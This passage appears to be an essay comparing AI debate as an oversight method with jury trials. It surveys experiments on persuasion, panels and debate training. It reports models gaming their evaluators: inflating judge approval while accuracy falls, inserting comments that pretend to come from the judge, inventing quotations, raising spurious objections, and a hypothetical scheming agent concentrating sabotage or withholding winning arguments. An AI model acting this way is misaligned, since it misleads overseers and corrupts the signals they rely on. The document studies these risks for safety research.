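Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested something less innocent than putting events in order: styles of persuasion designed to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. The researchers told both debaters to interpret the facts without inventing any.

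They then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles: longer speeches, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or facts arranged to anchor the judge's first impression. They rewrote the honest debater's speeches in some debates and the dishonest debater's in others. This produced 64 manipulated debates to compare with four ordinary ones. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who was guilty.

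On average, the styles moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater who would otherwise win half the time would win about 59 percent of debates by using such a style.

The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant individually. The experimenters had planned for only about 80 readers per style, too few to tell which styles work. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so a reader who preferred them wasn't necessarily fooled by their length.

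The 8.6 points may overstate the usual effect of such styles, because Liu and colleagues first tested each manipulated debate on six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. But training a debater on verdicts would select speeches in a similar way, over far more attempts and with the same judge the debater has to persuade.

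Liu and colleagues also left the other side's speeches as they were in the ordinary debate, so that side could not respond to the manipulation, for example by pointing out a false dilemma. The experiment therefore shows only that such tricks can sway a judge when nobody exposes them.

Exposing manipulative tactics might well have helped. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulative side afterwards had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. But people who already disbelieved a debater may have been more likely to call it manipulative.

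Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. However, the honest debater always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier to solve. An experiment by D. C. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, gives some independent support for an advantage in going first, since mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses and testimony came first.

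Those two accuracy figures average about 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Nobody judged the stories without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether the debates helped. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. This fits the concern raised by the story model, since a motive makes an accusation a better story without making it true. It could also mean that some stories had clearer physical evidence.

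Emotional rhetoric can hurt the person who uses it. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 language models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Most verdicts stayed the same, but 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average after reading the statement. Models playing jurors are weak evidence about people, and the cases had no correct verdicts. Still, the result suggests that a debater would have to learn different rhetoric for different AI judges.

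Advocates can also persuade without manipulating. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

### Beliefs that judges bring with them

Many judges lean towards an answer before the debate begins. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tested how debate affects such judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. For example, someone who thought that supersonic aircraft had never existed might read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

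The judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy among judges who heard a single consultant did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The comparison is not decisive, partly because the debate group happened to start with lower accuracy. Its accuracy would have risen to about 50 percent even if its members had answered the second time by tossing a coin. The two groups finished nine percentage points apart. The percentages imply 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, and groups of this size would differ by that much by chance about a quarter of the time.

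Judges in another condition, who read a debate alone before discussing it, provide better support. Adding them brings the total to roughly 220 people, of whom 61.3 percent were right after reading, a result unlikely to be due to luck. Confidence was somewhat informative, since judges who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but this is still well below the 91 percent that Blackstone's ratio implies.

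Recchia and colleagues found that earlier successes in human oversight probably came partly from people knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. This matters less here because the judges were not experts, and those in the debate group were wrong more often than right at the start.

AI judges did not benefit as consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge doesn't have. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so the debaters had little to add and could confuse them.

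The experimenters also told some AI judges to adopt a false belief. Debate corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro fairly often but made GPT-5.2 hold to the false belief more. These results are hard to interpret because the experimenters also told the models to change their minds if they heard strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been acting out the role it was assigned.

### Whether a panel does better than one judge

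The mathematical argument for juries dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the first and simplest jury theorem. Suppose each juror has a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three jurors will be right 65 percent of the time, a majority of seven will be right 71 percent of the time, and a large enough jury will almost always be right.

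A shared misconception reverses the effect. If each juror has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of seven is right 29 percent of the time. Jurors who are right 75 percent of the time on two thirds of questions, and 30 percent of the time on the rest because a shared misconception misleads most of them, still average 60 percent. But even a very large jury of such people will get only two thirds of the questions right.

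A dishonest debater has an incentive to look for the questions in the remaining third. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for learning to win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. In a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue that judge hacking could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries with diverse members might reduce the danger.

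Carro and colleagues tested panels partly by regrouping the answers of their human judges. A simple majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result for any human panel. These percentages imply 72 groups, so after the debate weighted voting got 47 right and simple voting 45, a difference too small to show that weighting helps.

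People discussed in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, but this did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. In Salerno and colleagues' mock trials, by contrast, jurors became much more sceptical of the weaker expert after deliberating. Discussion may help mainly when some members of a group have understood a point that others missed.

Voting did not significantly improve the performance of panels of AI judges, and discussion could make them worse. In seven-member panels that used one model for every judge, judges in the minority abandoned a correct view 16.5 percent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In mixed panels, they abandoned a correct view 11.1 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The judges in mixed panels differed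 both in the underlying model and in the personal background they had to imitate, so it is unclear from this experiment which difference mattered.

Other measurements suggest that independence is hard to get. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that in panels of judges built from a single model, the correlation between errors on one benchmark was between 0.66 and 0.97, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. By a standard correction for correlated samples, seven votes with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. Panels that mixed families of models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

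Changing what the debaters have to prove may be more promising. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, say 1 percent, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may overrule human answers as long as his objections would cover no more than 1 percent of all questions. The other, Alice, wins only if her argument survives. To stop Bob from inventing objections during the debate, a saved copy of him decides which answers to overrule, much as in cross-examination. The judge can test that copy on random questions to check that it doesn't object too often.

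The weak point is what counts as "all questions". People may be wrong about 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer a debate towards unusual questions. If every debate ends on a question in that 1 percent, people could be wrong every time. Irving acknowledges this problem and has no complete answer. A reader raised a related worry, that Bob could overrule every answer on the narrow subject under dispute, because that subject is a tiny fraction of everything people might be asked about.

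Another question in the comments was how to measure the human error rate when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion was to compare people's ordinary answers with those of larger expert teams who take more time. Another was to raise the assumed rate until debate stops being useful, then lower it slightly. This would show how cautious developers can be, but not how often people are wrong.

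### How often juries are wrong

Legal researchers have the same trouble measuring errors. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal jury trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of the cases, counting each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal. The jury was more lenient in 19 percent, and the judge was in 3 percent. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found about 75 percent agreement in some 300 trials from 2000 and 2001.

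When a judge and jury disagree on a verdict, one of them must be wrong, though both can be wrong when they agree. If they agree in 75 of 100 cases, they make at least 25 mistakes between them. If judges are at least as accurate as juries, juries make at least half of those mistakes. Bruce Spencer used this reasoning in 2007 to estimate that juries in the newer set of cases were right at most 87 percent of the time. With stronger assumptions, Spencer put the share of mistaken convictions at about 10 percent, but warned that the cases were not a representative sample.

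Juries could be less accurate than this, because judge and jury hear the same advocates tell the same stories and may be misled in the same way. If both were wrong in ten of the 75 cases where they agreed, juries would be right only 77.5 percent of the time, and the agreement rate would be the same. Juries could also be more accurate, if judges were wrong in most of the 25 cases where the two disagreed. Some disagreements may be about how much doubt is reasonable rather than about what happened.

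Death sentences provide a different kind of evidence, because lawyers keep looking for mistakes while a client faces execution. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) studied 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. Of these, 117 (1.6 percent) had been exonerated. Most of the others had left death row, often for a life sentence, and the search for errors usually slows down after that. The researchers estimated that at least 4.1 percent would eventually have been exonerated if everyone had remained under threat of execution.

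Gross and colleagues call that figure conservative because some innocent people never find the proof they need. It covers only false convictions in an unusual group of cases, so it can't be applied to burglary trials or treated as a competing estimate to Spencer's 10 percent. Most disputes never reach a jury, but *Jury Decision Making* points out that predictions about verdicts influence settlements and plea bargains. A predictable jury error can therefore affect people who never have a trial.

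Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, asks how anyone could show that AI judges are more accurate than human ones. The easiest test would be to compare AI decisions with human judges' decisions, but an AI that copied every human mistake would get a perfect score.

Pennington and Hastie could show that the order of evidence changed verdicts, but not whether the verdicts were correct. Liu and colleagues used detective stories with known solutions, so they could see when a manipulative style had led people to accuse an innocent suspect. This method depends on reliable answers, though, and no independent expert checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote.

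Researchers also choose how hard the questions are. Liu and colleagues picked the most suspicious innocent character in each story, and Carro and colleagues picked subjects that few people know well. Their accuracy figures are therefore not error rates for debate in general. Such experiments are better for measuring what a change in procedure does when the questions stay the same. For example, repeating the detective debates with an opponent who can answer the manipulated speeches would show how much of the 8.6-point shift remains.

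## What happens when the advocates get stronger

Liu and colleagues' manipulated speeches swayed people when nobody answered them. A skilled advocate may do less harm if the opponent is equally skilled. AI developers can match the two sides by using two copies of one model, but in court one party often has a much better lawyer than the other.

### Choosing the most persuasive arguments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported an early test of what happens when both debaters improve. The test used the same kind of hidden-story questions as the New York University experiment. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The second model wasn't told which answer was right, so it selected for persuasiveness alone.

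With the most persuasive debaters, AI judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent. They scored 54 and 78 percent with a single consultant, and 48 and 60 percent without help.

Those figures don't show that skill helped, because less persuasive debaters might have done as well. Evidence that it did comes from a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models. Each debater later argued against a copy of itself, and judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters had better tournament records. Extra persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the correct answer than when they defended the incorrect one.

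By contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for incorrect ones. The result fits Michael and colleagues' expectation that debate's advantage over consultancy would grow as advocates became more skilled.

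The result may depend on the verified quotations. The researchers point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Training debaters to win

Picking the best of 16 arguments doesn't change the model. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* instead trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on verdicts from debates against itself. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had tuned on human judgments, partly because the untuned version agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time.

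The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 percent before this training to 67 percent after it. The judge was four percentage points more accurate in debates between two copies of the trained debater than in debates between two copies of the untrained one. Consultants also learned to convince the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted 70 percent fewer, though this drop was barely significant. Nearly all the quotations in the trained consultant's second speech repeated those in its first. The researchers suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one, so a debater gains less from making it.

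Rebuttal contributed little. The judge also read speeches by two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who had not seen each other's arguments.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer therefore accounts for seven of the nine points by which debate beat a single consultant. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because lies are easy to refute, but these debaters seem to have helped mainly by finding evidence for their own side, as the advocates in the economic models do.

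### Training without an opponent

A model trained on a judge's verdicts without an opponent can quickly learn judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school arithmetic problems. An AI judge saw each problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer, and the model's reward was the judge's confidence in the solution. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted on new problems rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 25 percent.

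Some of the false answers were almost entirely right. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model works out each number correctly but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. One of the strongest judges in the experiment accepted this answer.

Wang's experiment shows that a weak model can, with enough practice, learn to fool a mediocre judge, even one much more capable than itself. Wang compared a judge with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) supervising a model with half a billion, and a judge with 7 billion supervising a model with 1.5 billion. The smaller judge had a proportionally larger lead over its model, but its model learned to fool it 3.5 times sooner. Across 12 pairings, the extent of the hacking depended more clearly on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start than on its lead. Twelve pairings are too few to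 rule out an effect of the lead, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they supervised.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported on training a critic alongside the model it criticises. In their experiment, one Gemini model solved mathematics problems as Alice and criticised the solutions as Bob. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge was a smaller Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

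The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six accepted Alice's answer, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers compared this with training Alice on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training her on the correct answers.

| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
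| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the correct answers with a judge cost 4.7 percentage points, and adding the critic recovered 2.1 of them, or about 45 percent.

The critic helped more after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without a critic, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With one, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because the researchers could see the peak only by checking Alice's work against the correct answers, and developers without such answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

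Without a critic, Alice used crude methods, inserting comments into her solutions that pretended to come from the judge or Bob. By 30 percent of the way through training, she was doing this about 90 percent of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't develop this habit, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why the critic kept the judge reliable.

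They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training on verdicts overrode the instruction, and her accuracy rose to a similar peak. They call this a relatively mild test, because a prompt may be much easier to override than learned deceptive behaviour.

In another version, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply improved the verdicts and brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the normal judge and a critic. However, she relied partly on capital letters and accusations against Bob, so neither debater argued in a way the researchers wanted.

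### Critics that fool the judge

The main experiment worked only because the researchers limited Bob's criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted points if he went over. In preliminary runs without a limit, his criticisms grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

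If Bob wins no matter what Alice writes, her reward is close to zero whether her answer is right or wrong, so she learns little. The 150-word limit prevents this, but it may be too short to explain a subtle mistake. Courts also limit the length of briefs, though mainly to save readers time.

Instructions to be honest didn't solve the problem. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, because objecting earned him more reward.

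In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, critics learned to raise harsh but spurious objections. Some first agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept improving.

That is possible because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the critic is so intimidating that the judge accepts only 10 percent of correct solutions and 2 percent of incorrect ones. The judge is then wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still five times as likely as an incorrect one to earn a reward. A court with the same record would fail 90 percent of people with good claims.

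Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, and its critic and judge had little left to learn about checking them.

### Does the critic have to improve too?

Debate training is expensive partly because half of it goes to training the critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested whether the critic needs to improve. To imitate training, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then favoured those that did best with a weaker judge. This let them strengthen each role separately.

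On programming tasks, favouring solutions that impressed the judge made the proposer less accurate, but adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Favouring the strongest criticisms made no detectable further difference on programming tasks, visual puzzles or formal mathematical proofs.

Rebuttals helped on the programming tasks and the puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate. The experiment covered only 28 problems, and its estimates became noisier as the researchers selected more strongly, so it could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

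Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. In their preliminary experiments, training her against fixed critics worked no better than training her without a critic. The two results may be compatible, because choosing the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than thousands of rounds of training, in which a proposer can learn what that particular critic misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that improving the critic may help only once the proposer has learned to beat a fixed one.

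A critic's raw strength may also be a worse measure of its usefulness than how much better it is than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that this gap predicted whether the critic would help, but the judge's overall capability did not.

### A better lawyer for one side

A better lawyer's effect on a case is hard to measure because lawyers and clients choose each other. A lawyer who wins often may be good or may accept only strong cases. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) avoids this problem by studying murder cases in Philadelphia, where lawyers were assigned in rotation. From April 1993, the courts assigned every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, a non-profit with salaried staff. For the other four, judges appointed private lawyers,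 whom the county paid.

Anderson and Heaton studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The clerk followed a rotation, so the assignment was close to random, and the two groups were similar in age, race and most other respects. The table compares defendants by their first assignment.

| Outcome | Appointed private lawyer | Public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% |
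| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% |

These differences understate the effect of having a public defender, because many defendants changed lawyers. Only 59 percent of those assigned a public defender still had one at their formal arraignment, and 16 percent of the others had one by then. The assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for about 44 defendants in 100. Dividing the 6.7-point gap in life sentences by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 points for those defendants.

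After adjusting for other differences, Anderson and Heaton estimate that public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19 percent, life sentences by 62 percent and expected time in prison by 24 percent. The evidence is stronger for sentences than for convictions, because the raw gap in murder convictions was only 2.2 points and not statistically significant. Dividing that gap by 0.44 gives a reduction of about 9 percent, and the rest of the 19 percent seems to come from the adjustments.

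If the 15-point estimate is right, at least 15 in every 100 defendants whose type of lawyer depended on the rotation would have received a life sentence with one type but not the other. Anderson and Heaton call the lawyer's effect "noise" because, under nearly every theory of punishment, the outcome should depend on the offender and the crime. Their data can't show which outcomes were correct. Better lawyers may have protected innocent people, obtained lighter sentences for guilty ones, or both.

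Much of the difference may also have arisen before trial, since the public defender's clients pleaded guilty more often. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. Appointed lawyers could therefore earn much more from a long trial but nothing from extra preparation. The public defender assigned two lawyers to each case, with investigators as needed, and could hire experts without asking a judge for money.

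The study therefore measures the effect of pay, time and organisation as well as skill. The equivalent in AI debate would be giving one debater more computing power and a better incentive to use it.

### Equal skill and unequal positions

Two copies of a model are equally skilled, but one may have the harder position to defend. The reading-comprehension researchers measured skill on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. If one debater's rating is D points higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

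1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Suppose defending the true answer adds 100 points to a debater's rating. Two copies of a model have the same basic rating, so the honest one wins 64 percent of the time. If the dishonest debater is a different model with a basic rating 200 points higher, it is 100 points ahead overall and wins 64 percent of the time. Using copies prevents that. But if defending the true answer subtracts 100 points instead, the honest copy wins only 36 percent of the time, and matching the debaters more closely won't help.

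In both *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, pairs of different debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides in between. Swapping compares the debaters fairly, but it doesn't change how hard the true answer is to defend.

One role can also be easier than the other. Alice and Bob were the same model, yet without word limits Bob won almost every debate. Alice had to solve the problem, while Bob only had to make the judge doubt her solution. Courts deliberately create such an imbalance by requiring the prosecution to prove guilt and letting the defence win by raising a reasonable doubt.

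Knowing the truth is also easier than getting a judge to accept it. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to judge solutions accurately when they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They attribute the slow improvement to a judge that may be hard to persuade or inconsistent. A more knowledgeable debater may therefore help the judge only slightly more.

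### Which errors training can tolerate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might use debate training to argue that an AI system is safe. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The developer would have to show that the agent has learned to debate well, that an agent that debates well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases, that continued training keeps this share small while the agent works, and that so few errors can't cause a disaster.

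They expect a judge's random errors to average out during training. If a judge reverses 20 percent of its verdicts at random, an answer that should win still wins 80 percent of the time, and the model learns to give such answers. In Lechner and colleagues' model, however, each wrong verdict can lead to several more mistakes. Systematic errors don't average out, because the model being trained learns to provoke them.

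The argument also requires that a small number of bad actions can't do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each research run, gets 0.1 percent of them wrong, and would need ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. It makes one error per run on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten in one run is less than one in a million. But a scheming agent might save its errors for one run. In the sketch, developers would therefore keep training the agent while it works and reset its data centre between runs. They would also use a paper only if it passed all of several debates.

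Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. One of the largest gaps is that a model might deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, if a debater never uses a certain honest counterargument, the judge can't reward it. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

A court can't defend a verdict in this way. In a murder trial, one wrong conviction is already the serious harm that the argument is meant to rule out. If a Philadelphia defendant received a life sentence because the rotation assigned them a weaker lawyer, it doesn't help them that the next defendant had a better one. The same kind of luck would do little damage in training, because a model learns from thousands of verdicts and no single one matters much.

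When courts choose a standard of proof, they accept that some verdicts will be wrong. Accepting those errors can justify the standard, but it gives no reason to leave a particular innocent person in prison. Courts also can't copy the safeguard of requiring a paper to pass several debates, because they don't routinely try a defendant several times with different lawyers and convict only if every jury agrees.

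AI debate faces the same difficulty when someone uses it to decide whether to take a single irreversible action. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails in such cases. One idea they hope to develop is to have the system propose many actions and apply something like the continued training to those proposals before anyone carries one out.
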